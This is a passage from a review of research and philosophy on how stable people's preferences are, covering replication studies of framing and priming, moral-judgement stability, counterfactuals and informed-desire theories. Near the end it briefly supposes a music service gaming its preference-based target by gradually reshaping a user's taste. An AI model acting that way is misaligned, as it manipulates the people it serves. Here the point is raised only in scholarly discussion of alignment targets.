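Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated this experiment and eleven others in the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. The project tested 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. The effect of the disease wording was about half its original size. It corresponds to a gap of roughly 28 percentage points, so more than a quarter of people would change their answer if the wording changed. The effect was about as strong online as in the laboratory, and outside the United States as inside it.

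Klein and colleagues also repeated a question from 1941 about speeches against democracy. In the original survey, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow such speeches, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The new results went in the same direction in nearly every sample. But the reported effect, a d of 1.96, would mean a gap of up to 70 percentage points, compared with 16 in the original, so it seems safer to trust the direction than the size.

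Smaller changes to a question can also change people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked 181 people whether they would go to another branch of a shop, 20 minutes away, to save $5. Among those offered the saving on a cheap item, 68% said yes, compared with 29% of those offered it on an expensive one. When researchers repeated this with 7,228 people and updated prices, the figures were 49% and 32%.

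Other wording effects have failed to replicate. In 1993 Eldar Shafir asked 170 people to imagine deciding a custody case between an average parent and a second parent with striking virtues and faults. The second parent was chosen by 64% of those asked who should get custody and 55% of those asked who should be denied it. If the wording made no difference, the two figures would add up to 100%. Researchers later put the case to 7,901 people and got 45.5% and 47.6%, a small effect in the opposite direction. A separate study repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people and found an average effect of almost exactly zero.

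People's answers can also shift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Klein and colleagues gave people figures that were clearly too high or too low before asking them to estimate quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. The figures had a large effect on the estimates, with d between 1.17 and 2.42. But these are questions of fact, and someone who has no idea how many people live in Chicago could reasonably treat the figure as a hint.

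In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to avoid giving people hints about what products were worth. They asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, and to say whether they would pay that price for each of six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy it. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers.

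Attempts to repeat this have found weaker effects or none. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found in 2012 that the same procedure had very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of gambles. In 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated a related experiment, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect than the original experiment had. Arbitrary numbers may well slightly change what someone will pay, but we shouldn't expect them to triple it.

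The original study also found that almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one, whatever their social security number. The number therefore hardly affects which of two similar products Ana prefers, but it does affect the total if somebody adds her dollar figures to Ben's.

### Mood and incidental cues

Klein and colleagues repeated two of the well-known experiments that had seemed to show that people's judgements depend on cues they barely notice, and found no sign of either effect. In one of the original experiments, Americans guessed what time of day four photographs were taken and then answered questions about politics. Those whose photographs included an American flag gave more conservative answers. In the other, people who filled in a form with a faint picture of $100 bills in the background expressed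 more support for the existing social system. Klein and colleagues tested the flag on nearly 4,900 Americans and the money on more than 6,300 people. They also looked separately at the people who did these tasks first, in case earlier parts of the session had interfered, and again found no effect.

Two other priming effects also failed to replicate in large samples. In a study of 300 online workers, people who had unscrambled sentences about heat worried more about global warming than people who had unscrambled sentences about cold. In a study of 27 people, those who had copied out a story about sabotaging a colleague found cleaning products more desirable than those who had copied out a story about helping one. Neither effect appeared when researchers repeated the first study with 4,204 people and the second with 7,001.

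Disgust is a more serious case, because people might expect it to affect moral judgement. Psychologists had reported that bad smells, dirty rooms and unpleasant tastes make people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin collected 50 published and unpublished studies and found a small average effect (d = 0.11). The effect fell to −0.01 when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

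Tastes and smells had the strongest effects in Landy and Goodwin's analysis, so eleven laboratories repeated an experiment on taste. In the original, 57 students drank something bitter, something sweet or water, and those given the bitter drink judged a set of misdeeds more severely. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues reported the results of the repeat in 2020. It had 1,137 participants, and the bitter drink did not make their judgements harsher.

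These experiments used mild, brief moods. A sip of something bitter is not much like grief, exhaustion or being drunk, so the results don't justify ignoring Ana's state if she has just been to a funeral. They do suggest that nobody needs to record minor details of the setting, such as whether there was a flag on the wall.

Despite these failures, some recent experiences, such as seeing an anchor or answering an earlier question, can substantially affect judgement. The difference may be that a figure for the height of Everest bears on the question that follows it, whereas a picture of a banknote has little to do with whether society is fair. This explanation fits the results here, but the experiments weren't designed to test it.

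### The order of the questions

In 1950 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in. More said yes if they were first asked whether communist countries should let American reporters in, presumably because it seemed unfair to demand something and then refuse it to others. Klein and colleagues found the same effect when they asked their American participants about North Korea. The effect was small, but larger than in the original study.

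Another effect of order did not replicate in a larger study. In a 1991 study, 100 people rated their satisfaction with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second, which suggested that people judged their lives by whatever they had just been thinking about. When the study was repeated with 7,460 people, the correlation was slightly lower when the relationship question came first (0.38) than when it came second (0.44).

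The order in which moral cases are presented affects even professional philosophers, who might be expected to resist such influences on questions they have studied for years. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in 2012 with pairs of cases, including versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. People tend to judge diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person more harshly if they have just considered pushing a man in front of it. The effects of order were about as large among philosophers as among other academics and people outside universities. Order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

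In a second study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to pause and think about different ways of describing the case before answering. This did not reduce the effect of order, or the effect of wording in a version of the disease problem. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, were no less affected.

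### Asking the same person again

Most of these experiments compare groups, so they show how people's answers shift on average. To learn how steady Ana's judgements are, someone has to ask her the same question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again with the characters renamed.

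The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. About half the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14% of cases, the person switched from judging an act right to judging it wrong, or the reverse. These switches were least common in the dilemma about a surgeon who could kill one patient for organs (8%) and most common in a dilemma about gas (20%). More than half the participants (54%) switched on at least one of the six dilemmas.

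To check whether participants had changed their minds for good reasons, which would be no defect, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of them to judge the dilemmas a third time after another week. People who had reached a better view through thought should mostly have kept it, but ratings that had changed between the first and second sessions were more likely to change again. People who said they had changed their minds through thought or discussion accounted for only about a sixth of the changes.

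Some of the changes may be errors in using the scale, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge. People paid a dollar to respond to dilemmas may also take them less seriously than they would take a real decision. But anyone who wants to use Ana's answers to settle a question still has a problem, because they can't tell from the form whether she answered carelessly or changed her mind.

Asking people to choose between options avoids the small slips they can make when rating on a seven-point scale. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They were concerned about AI systems that learn moral preferences from surveys, which usually ask each person only once. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had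 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled.

Three of the six pairs were easy. In one from the second study, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years, could not work and was severely obese. Participants chose the first patient 99.7% of the time, and people gave their own usual answer 99.6% of the time. The other three pairs were harder. In one of them, one patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, while the other would gain 20 years and could work longer hours. Choices split 53% to 47%, and people gave their own usual answer about 86% of the time. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on the hard pairs. They did so more often on pairs that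 they found difficult or took longer to decide.

Two answers about that hard pair will match about 50% of the time if they come from different people chosen at random, and about 76% of the time if they come from one person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time. By this rough estimate, naming the person removes about half of the disagreement. The rest remains because the same person doesn't always give the same answer.

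### What can be left out

The table compares the size of several effects, in Cohen's d, as first reported and in a much larger replication. A negative number means the effect went the other way.

| What the experimenters changed | First study | Large repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem: lives saved or deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Scarf or coat, seen apart | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| $5 off a cheap or an expensive item | about 0.9 | 0.40 |
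| Order of the questions about reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| American flag in the photographs | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Banknotes in the background | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Sentences about heat or cold | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Copying a story about a misdeed | 1.02 | 0.00 |

A setting therefore has to include the question format, because a person's preference can reverse depending on whether they choose between options, price them or see them side by side. It should also include the wording if the options involve risk, what the person knows about any unfamiliar numbers, and any earlier questions on a related subject. It can leave out flags, banknotes and bitter drinks.

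The effect of the rest of the state depends mainly on how close the decision is. Ana's mood on Monday is unlikely to change her judgement of the easy pair of patients, but she may judge the hard pair differently on Tuesday, even if nobody can say what has changed. Judgements of taste may vary even more. The listeners who rated the same singing twice in one session were less consistent than the people who judged the moral dilemmas a week apart, although some of that gap may be due to the similarity of the recordings.

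In the kidney studies, each person was steady on the same questions that nearly everyone agreed on, so almost any participant would have served as the reference person. Naming one individual is most useful where people differ from each other but each is sure of their own view. Boerstler and colleagues did not include questions of this kind, but such questions probably exist. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies in which people rated general statements about morality on two occasions. The correlations between the two sets of ratings were 0.82 and 0.75 for statements about purity, compared with 0.68 and 0.46 for statements about fairness. A person's concern for purity is therefore probably stable from month to month, even though it may differ greatly from their neighbour's.

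## What it takes to fix a state of mind

Suppose a group ranks melodies by Ana's preferences "when she is calm". Ana can be calm after a good night's sleep, after two glasses of wine or on a long train journey, and she may rank the melodies differently each time. The group can describe her state in more detail, but each added detail makes the state harder to reproduce.

### From a label to a snapshot

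A label such as "calm" or "sober" is the least precise kind of description. It is easy to get Ana into a state that fits the label, but a vast number of states fit it. If she likes the melodies almost equally, there is no reason to expect her to rank them the same way in every one of those states.

A procedure describes what to do to Ana instead of how she feels. One procedure is to let her sleep for eight hours, give her breakfast, tell her who wrote the melodies, play each one once and ask which she would rather hear again. Anybody can follow these steps, but they leave much uncontrolled, such as the tune she heard on the way in. The kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues followed a procedure, and people still wavered on the hard pairs. Repeating a procedure doesn't quite reproduce the state, because Ana may remember the last time.

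A snapshot is a complete physical description of Ana's brain and body at one instant, so only one state fits it. It must come with an equally complete description of the input, which is everything that reaches her senses until she answers. Nobody can record such a state or put her back into it, but the question is still well-defined. If the laws of nature determine what happens next, only one response can follow. If chance plays a part, the snapshot gives a probability for each response.

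| Description | States that fit | Reproducible? | One answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label ("calm") | A vast number | Easily, but only loosely | Only if the choice is easy for her |
| Procedure | Fewer, but still very many | Yes, apart from her memory of earlier sessions | On easy choices, yes; on hard ones, only a most frequent answer |
| Snapshot and input | One | No | One response, or one probability for each response |

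### What the person has in mind

A full snapshot of Ana's state would be unnecessary if we knew which parts of it affected the choice. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, propose that the choice depends on which properties of the options currently motivate her. For instance, someone who has had gallstones may start choosing food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich.

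In their model, a person's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that motivate the person at the time. The person also has a "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties and stays the same when M changes. To compare two options, list the properties in M that each option has, and see which list the weighing relation ranks higher:

x is at least as good as y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

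Their example is a choice of cakes. Suppose Ana's weighing relation is:

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

She can choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet. If only sweetness motivates her, the sweet cake has {sweet} and the healthy cake has the empty list { }, so she prefers the sweet one. If only health motivates her, the sweet cake has { } and the healthy cake has {healthy}, so she prefers the healthy one. Her ranking flips although the cakes and her weighing relation stay the same. If both properties motivate her, she prefers the healthy cake, because {healthy} ranks above {sweet}.

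It may be impossible for every relevant property to motivate Ana at once, so we can't always define her real preference as the one she would have in that state. Dietrich and List allow some properties to crowd out others. They mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of paid and unpaid blood donors, which suggested that people who think about the payment can lose sight of the good they are doing. If sweetness and health could never motivate Ana together, her preferences in every state would be the same whether {healthy} ranked above or below {sweet}, so they wouldn't show which mattered more to her.

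Dietrich and List doubt that learning new facts can explain every apparent change in preference. An economist might explain Ana's case this way, saying that her preferences never change and she only learns new facts about the cakes. But a man who is trying to stop drinking may stay out of a bar because he expects to find wine tempting once inside, even if he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine. So a description of someone's state has to include what they have in mind, as well as what they know.

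The model doesn't show how to find out which properties motivate Ana at a given moment. Dietrich and List leave that to psychology. Without some hypothesis about these properties, the model could fit almost any behaviour, but even a modest hypothesis makes it testable. For example, if at most three properties can motivate a person at once, there are at most eight possible lists of which ones an option has (2 × 2 × 2), so the person can sort options into no more than eight levels.

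### What Ana would have said

Usually nobody puts Ana into the chosen state, so the group has to rely on a claim about what she would have said in it. Philosophers call such claims counterfactuals. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the best-known account of when they are true. On this account, "If Ana were rested, she would choose the first melody" is true if, among the possible situations in which she is rested, she chooses it in those most like the actual situation. Lewis accepted that "most like" is vague, and thought counterfactuals are vague in the same way.

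One difficulty is that Ana could have become rested in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals has an example from Frank Jackson about a thrill-seeking friend who sits on the edge of a roof with no net below. It seems right that your friend would have died if they had jumped. It also seems right that they would have survived, because they aren't suicidal and would have jumped only with a net in place. The answer depends on whether we imagine the jump with no net or change the past to explain why they jumped. Suppose Ana is tired because she sat up all night with a sick child. "If she had been rested" could mean that she slept while somebody else looked after the child, in which case she might be worried. It could also mean that the child was well, in which case she might be cheerful and prefer a different melody.

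Asking Ana what she prefers can also change her state of mind. "Would you like the healthy cake or the sweet one?" makes her think about both health and sweetness, even if she had been thinking only of sugar. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on how people form preferences and conclude that eliciting a preference affects how it forms. The group can count the question as part of the input, but its answer is then about Ana after she hears the question and may not show what she preferred before.

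The remaining difficulty is chance. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Alan Hájek borrows two stories from Stalnaker. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a coin, and somebody runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure it landed heads and Tweedledum is sure it landed tails, and one of them is right. In the second, somebody takes the coin before the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker sees little reason to think either must be right, and Hájek thinks both are wrong. If Ana's choice between two close melodies is like a coin toss, there may be no fact about which she would have chosen, however completely the group describes her beforehand.

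Hájek argues that most everyday counterfactuals are false for this reason, including "If I were to jump, I would come down", because quantum mechanics leaves a tiny chance that he wouldn't. He thinks they would be false even in a world without chance, because people state them so loosely. "If I were in my office" fits a huge number of arrangements of the air molecules, and in a few of those the air would collect in one corner and suffocate him. People do change their answers to hard questions from one day to the next, so Ana's case doesn't depend on possibilities like these, which most people will feel are too remote to matter. Other philosophers regard such counterfactuals as unsettled instead of false, but their view also leaves no definite answer about what Ana would have chosen.

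### Choosing a cut-off

The group could accept a probability as the answer. If Ana has an 86% chance of choosing the first melody, 0.86 can be the single output of V. With a snapshot, this probability depends only on the laws of nature, but with a procedure it also depends on how often each state that fits the procedure comes up. Testing Ana only in the mornings could therefore give a different number.

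To turn a probability of choosing an option into a preference, the group also needs a cut-off above which it will say that Ana "would" choose that option. Philosophers disagree about where to put the cut-off for counterfactuals in general. Hannes Leitgeb accepts any sufficiently high probability, while Hájek requires 100%.

Hájek shows that any cut-off below 100% can lead to a contradiction. Suppose the cut-off is 75%, and Ana has an 86% chance of giving her usual answer to each of ten hard questions, about the rate for one hard pair in the kidney studies. By the group's rule, she would give her usual answer to each question. But if her answers are independent, the chance that she gives all ten usual answers is 0.86^10, or about 22%. The chance that she departs from her usual answers at least once is therefore about 78%, which is also above the cut-off, so the same rule implies that she would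 do so. With a higher cut-off, it takes more questions to produce the contradiction.

Someone who wants to keep the cut-off can deny that a person who would do each of several things would do all of them. This is tolerable if the group only wants to compare two melodies, but it can prevent the group from ranking three or more. Suppose Ana is equally likely to be in any of three moods. In one she ranks three melodies A, B, C from best to worst, in another B, C, A, and in the last C, A, B. She then has a two-thirds chance each of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. With a cut-off of 60%, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. With a cut-off of 70%, she has no preference between any two of the melodies. Neither cut-off gives the group a best melody, although Ana has a complete ranking in every mood.

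### When the state changes the thing judged

Ana has drunk too much at a party and wants to drive home, and her friends are deciding whether to take her keys. Asking what she would want if she were sober doesn't help them decide. If she were sober, she could drive safely, so there would be no reason to take her keys and she would want to keep them.

Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, after a 1978 article by Robert Shope. As Robertson (2003) explains in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, the mistake is to analyse something by what would happen under a certain condition while overlooking how that condition interferes with the thing being analysed. A person may have good reason to look something up in the library, but if they already knew everything, they would not want to. Robertson also discusses David Sobel's example of a food that tastes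 so peculiar that people are glad to have tried it once but never want it again. Someone who has never tried the food has a reason to do so, but would refuse it if they already knew the taste from experience.

The usual remedy is to separate the state of the person judging from the situation they judge. The group asks what Ana, when sober, wants a friend to do on a night when she is drunk, rather than whether a sober Ana would want to lose her keys. In terms of V, sobriety is part of the state and drunkenness is part of the thing. Peter Railton made a similar separation in his 1986 account of what is good for a person. He asked what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual person to want, if the informed version were in the actual person's position.

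*Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a case in which this remedy fails. A man's strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider. A version of him with unlimited knowledge and intelligence would want to die if he were to find himself in the actual man's condition, because for him that would be a terrible decline. But the actual man hasn't declined, and dying would do him no good.

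One possible repair is to tie the desire to the actual man's intelligence, so that the brilliant version only wants never to be stupider than the actual man. Another is to have the brilliant version imagine that he has always been in the actual man's condition and say what he wants on that assumption. A reader objected that he would then have to use his superior knowledge while pretending not to have it. The reply was that he can use the facts he knows but must ignore the fact that he knows them. This seems possible, and people do something similar when they choose a first book on a subject for a beginner. With either repair, the group has to describe both the judge's state and the thing judged, and must describe the thing judged so that it stays the same when the judge's state changes.

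### Gaps in a fixed state

Suppose the group has solved all these problems, and Ana is in exactly the state of mind it chose. The group asks her to compare two lives she might lead, one as a cellist in Lisbon and the other as a doctor in a mountain village. She understands both and prefers neither, which leaves open whether the two lives are tied.

If the cellist earned €200 more a year, Ana would prefer that life to the cellist's original one, but she still wouldn't prefer it to the doctor's. If the original lives had been exactly tied, any improvement to one should have put it ahead. So they were not tied, and Ana has no ranking of the two. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

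The argument assumes that if one option is better than a second, it is also better than anything tied with the second. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences casts doubt on this. In a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first has no sugar and each later cup has one grain more than the cup before. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee can't taste a single grain, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next, but they clearly prefer the first cup to the last. The assumption must therefore fail somewhere along the row. But it fails there because the person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, whereas Ana notices the €200 and would like to have it.

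A better reply is that Ana does rank the lives but doesn't know which she ranks higher. A traveller who can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier may still be unable to tell after adding a pair of socks to one, even though one suitcase is heavier. The small-improvement argument can't rule out that Ana is in a similar position. But scales would show which suitcase is heavier, and it is hard to say what would make it true that Ana ranks the doctor's life higher if nothing she thinks, feels or does reveals it. If people often construct their preferences when someone asks, as Slovic believes, Ana may not have constructed one. Dietrich and List's model also allows for her having no ranking of the two lives, because a weighing relation doesn't have to rank every pair of combinations.

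The group could insist that Ana choose. Which life she would pick may then be definite, even if which life she prefers is not. But she could pick the doctor's life whether she prefers it, the two lives are tied, or she can't rank them. If the group could ask her afresh many times, adding a small bonus to one life would help to distinguish these cases. Without a bonus, Ana might pick each life about half the time whether they were tied or she couldn't rank them. Adding €200 to one life should make her pick it every time if they were tied, but might make little difference if she couldn't rank them.

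In practice, nobody can ask Ana again as if for the first time, because choosing can change what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people valued an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the group forces Ana to choose today, by next week she may have formed a real preference for the doctor's life because of the question. A forced choice is good enough for picking a record at a party, but it is poor evidence that one life is better than another by Ana's preferences. The group would learn more by letting her answer "I can't say".

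### Limiting the effect of questions

In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Stuart Armstrong, who studies how AI systems could learn what people want, suggests a way to limit how far questions change the person. He notes that people have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment but can easily call up others. He considers all the brief events that could make a person form a judgement during, say, a week, such as a question from a friend, an email or something on television. For each event, he asks what the person would think, even if they didn't say it, if that event were the first of these to happen that week.

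Every question therefore goes to Ana in the same state, before anyone has questioned her that week. Her answer to one question can't affect her answer to another, and nobody can lead her step by step to a view she would have rejected at the start. Armstrong still expects her answers to contradict each other, because they can depend on how and when a question comes up.

Armstrong is especially interested in questions that are new to the person, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. He wants to know what Ana would think on first meeting the problem, not what she would think if she were cleverer. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expects more contradictions here than with familiar questions, but thinks the pattern of contradictions is itself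 informative.

Nobody can carry out this procedure in full, because each week has only one first question. Armstrong proposes that an AI system estimate the answers instead. But the estimates would still be claims about what Ana would think, so they would face the same problems of vagueness and chance as other counterfactuals.

Kanwal and Tran object to using a snapshot of someone's preferences as the target for an AI system. People have passing urges, practical goals and lasting values, and a snapshot doesn't settle which should count when they conflict. Another problem is that the system may influence what people want. A music service could satisfy Ana by finding melodies she likes, or by gradually teaching her to like whatever is cheapest to supply. If the service measures success by her preferences at the end of the year, both methods work. Kanwal and Tran would instead limit how a system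 may change people over time, for example by requiring that they later endorse how it changed them.

Their objection about influence is strongest when the snapshot comes after the system has begun to affect the person. If the group uses Ana's preferences from before she joined the music service, the service can't improve its score by changing her taste. But it would also have to keep playing what she liked then, even if she has since come to love opera for reasons unrelated to the service.

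## Choosing a better-placed state: informed and ideal judges

A group that goes by Ana's preferences still has to choose which of her states to use, and some choices would be silly. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, notes that a theory could count only what people want on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or when on heroin. These rules narrow down the state about as well as "when she is calm" does, but they have little to do with what Ana cares about. The usual proposal, which philosophers call idealisation, is to choose a state in which she knows more, imagines things more accurately or reasons better than she normally does.

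The proposal is attractive because people often want things that they wouldn't want if they knew more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what they would enjoy, like someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it. If wanting something can make it good for a person, informed wants seem more likely to do so than uninformed ones.

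### From true judges to an advisor

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty depends on people's feelings, but he denied that everyone's feelings are an equally good guide to it. He relied on what he called true judges, who have good sense and fine perception, have practised judging the art in question, have compared many works and have put prejudice aside. He illustrated fine perception by retelling a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. Both like it, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

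Hume's standard of beauty is the joint verdict of true judges. He didn't expect them to agree about everything. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume thought such preferences were innocent and unavoidable. His judges can tell a great writer from a bad one, but they can't settle whether Ovid is better than Tacitus unless we also specify the judges' age.

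John Stuart Mill asked less of the judge in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He considered someone competent to compare two pleasures if they had experienced both. The better pleasure is the one that all or almost all competent judges clearly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If the judges disagree, the majority decides. This test nearly always gives an answer, but only about people in general. Later philosophers applied it to one person at a time. As Sobel puts it, if Ana is fully acquainted with two options and prefers the first for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then the first is better for her, whatever else is true of it.

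In a 1952 article on ethics, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer with powers that no human being has. It knows every fact that isn't a moral fact, and it can imagine all of them as vividly as if it were perceiving them. It has no special interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise like a normal person. Roughly, an act is right if any such observer would approve of it. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because its reactions have to determine what those facts are. Because the definition refers to any such observer, an act would be neither right nor wrong if two ideal observers reacted differently to it.

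Richard Brandt returned to the individual in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He imagined a person repeatedly bringing the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and called this process cognitive psychotherapy. A smoker might picture a diseased lung whenever he reached for a cigarette. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. He limited the facts to those available to the science of the person's own day. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reports Don Loeb's complaint that a limit of this kind makes a person's good depend too much on when they happen to live. David Velleman objected that the same facts can move people differently depending on how someone presents them. If the smoker would quit after seeing photographs but not after reading statistics, the verdict on his desire depends on which presentation counts as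 "as vividly as possible".

*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) goes through, one at a time, the revisions that led to Peter Railton's ideal advisor. The simplest view is that something is good for a person if and only if they desire it. This fails for someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, so the person needs full information about the drug. They may also need to know about the alternatives, be able to understand what they learn, have experienced the lives open to them, and reason well about means and ends.

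A person's informed version may have little in common with the original. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed version has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed version would love to spend his days on a hard problem, but this has little bearing on what would be good for the labourer. This is why Railton asked what the informed version would want the actual person to want. As an advisor, the informed version can love mathematics himself and still want something else for the labourer.

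Railton's definition doesn't say how the advisor should get from his own desires to his advice. Shemmer compares the advisor to John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. John wants this for his own sake, so his wish is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the definition was supposed to explain. Railton could instead have the advisor leave out whatever the labourer wouldn't enjoy, such as wine too fine for his palate, but Shemmer thinks this is circular too, because it relies on the ideas of pleasure and well-being.

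Even a kind advisor might change in ways the facts don't require. Suppose he has a religious conversion that his information permits but doesn't demand, and then wants the labourer to convert too. With the same information, he could have remained an unbeliever and given the opposite advice. Shemmer considers four interpretations of the advisor and finds only one that is coherent and gives definite answers. On that interpretation, the advisor can't want anything for the labourer that it would be unreasonable for the labourer to accept. But Shemmer argues that its answers don't match what people ordinarily think is good for a person.

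### Holding several lives in mind

The advisor has to know what both lives would be like for Ana to advise her on whether to become a cellist in Lisbon or a doctor in a mountain village. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) argued that an approach that requires this kind of knowledge is unworkable. In Gwern's outline of the argument, a judge who only reads about the lives may miss something that people can learn only by experience. A judge who lives them must either remember the earlier lives during the later ones or forget each life before starting the next.

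Remembering the earlier lives changes what the later ones are like. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already been through many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as a person who has never kissed anyone would. An advisor who arrives in the village after forty years of concerts may find the evenings unbearably quiet, but if the village came first, the advisor may find Lisbon unbearably loud. The advice could therefore depend on the order of the lives. Requiring the advisor to be "fully informed" doesn't settle that order, and even ten lives can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

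Forgetting lets the judge experience each life without the influence of the others, but she still has to compare them at some point. Her outlook changes with the life she is leading, so she may prefer being a cellist while she is a cellist and being a doctor while she is a doctor. If she got all her memories back at the end, she would again have to hold both outlooks at once. Someone could instead weigh her separate verdicts, but they would need a rule for the weights, much as they would if the cellist and the doctor were different people.

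Connie Rosati made a similar objection in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, people can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else. It is harder to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute insensitivity, because fully appreciating either one requires being a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to keep changing her personality, and would have none of her own with which to prefer one of them. Norlin replies that Rosati shows how puzzling such an advisor would be, but not that she is impossible. Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds, because no one can take up two conflicting points of view at the same time.

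Rosati also doubted that people would care what their advisors wanted for them. For example, a man who lacks empathy might freely tell his friends their faults. His advisor needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and may then want him to keep quiet. But this may move the man no more than the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate would move someone who hates it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are already part of what motivates them. The man therefore has a reason to listen to his advisor if he would like to be a kinder friend. If he has no such ideal, the advice may be definite and still have no authority for him.

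Gwern's main reply to Sobel is that judges don't have to be infallible. Any moral theory can go wrong in a strange enough situation, so rejecting judges for making mistakes would mean rejecting every theory. In a 2006 thesis that Gwern discusses, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time, using a points system to handle ties and circular preferences, and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. This would be a sensible way to advise Ana, but on Railton's theory the advisor's wishes make a life good for her, so there is nothing else for them to be accurate about. An advisor can be mistaken only by comparison with a better-informed one, and Sobel argues that a fully informed advisor can't exist.

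In the discussion of Gwern's outline, one reader objected that anybody can see that a day reading a good book is better than a day being beaten up by angry baboons. Gwern answered that solving an easy case doesn't show that anyone can solve every case. Another reader suggested that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. The day of reading would still count as better than the day with the baboons, but Ana may be left without advice in the cases where she most wants it.

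It may also be a mistake to ask one mind to compare whole lives. According to Sobel, Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin think it is enough to know how far a person's desires are satisfied within each life and how intense those desires are. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, likewise holds that what counts is how you feel about a life while you are leading it. On these views, nobody has to remember being a doctor while playing the cello, but somebody still has to compare the strength of the cellist's desires with that of the doctor's, although no one ever has both.

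### Settling for less information

The objections to full-information theories don't apply to theories that require less knowledge. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account on which people know all that they are capable of knowing, instead of all there is to know. Fumagalli (2025) takes a similar position in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He separates "ideal" preferences, which people would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities, from "informed" ones, which they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. His defence of theories based on informed preferences doesn't answer Sobel, Rosati and Loeb, because their objections are to the ideal theories, which he himself calls untenable.

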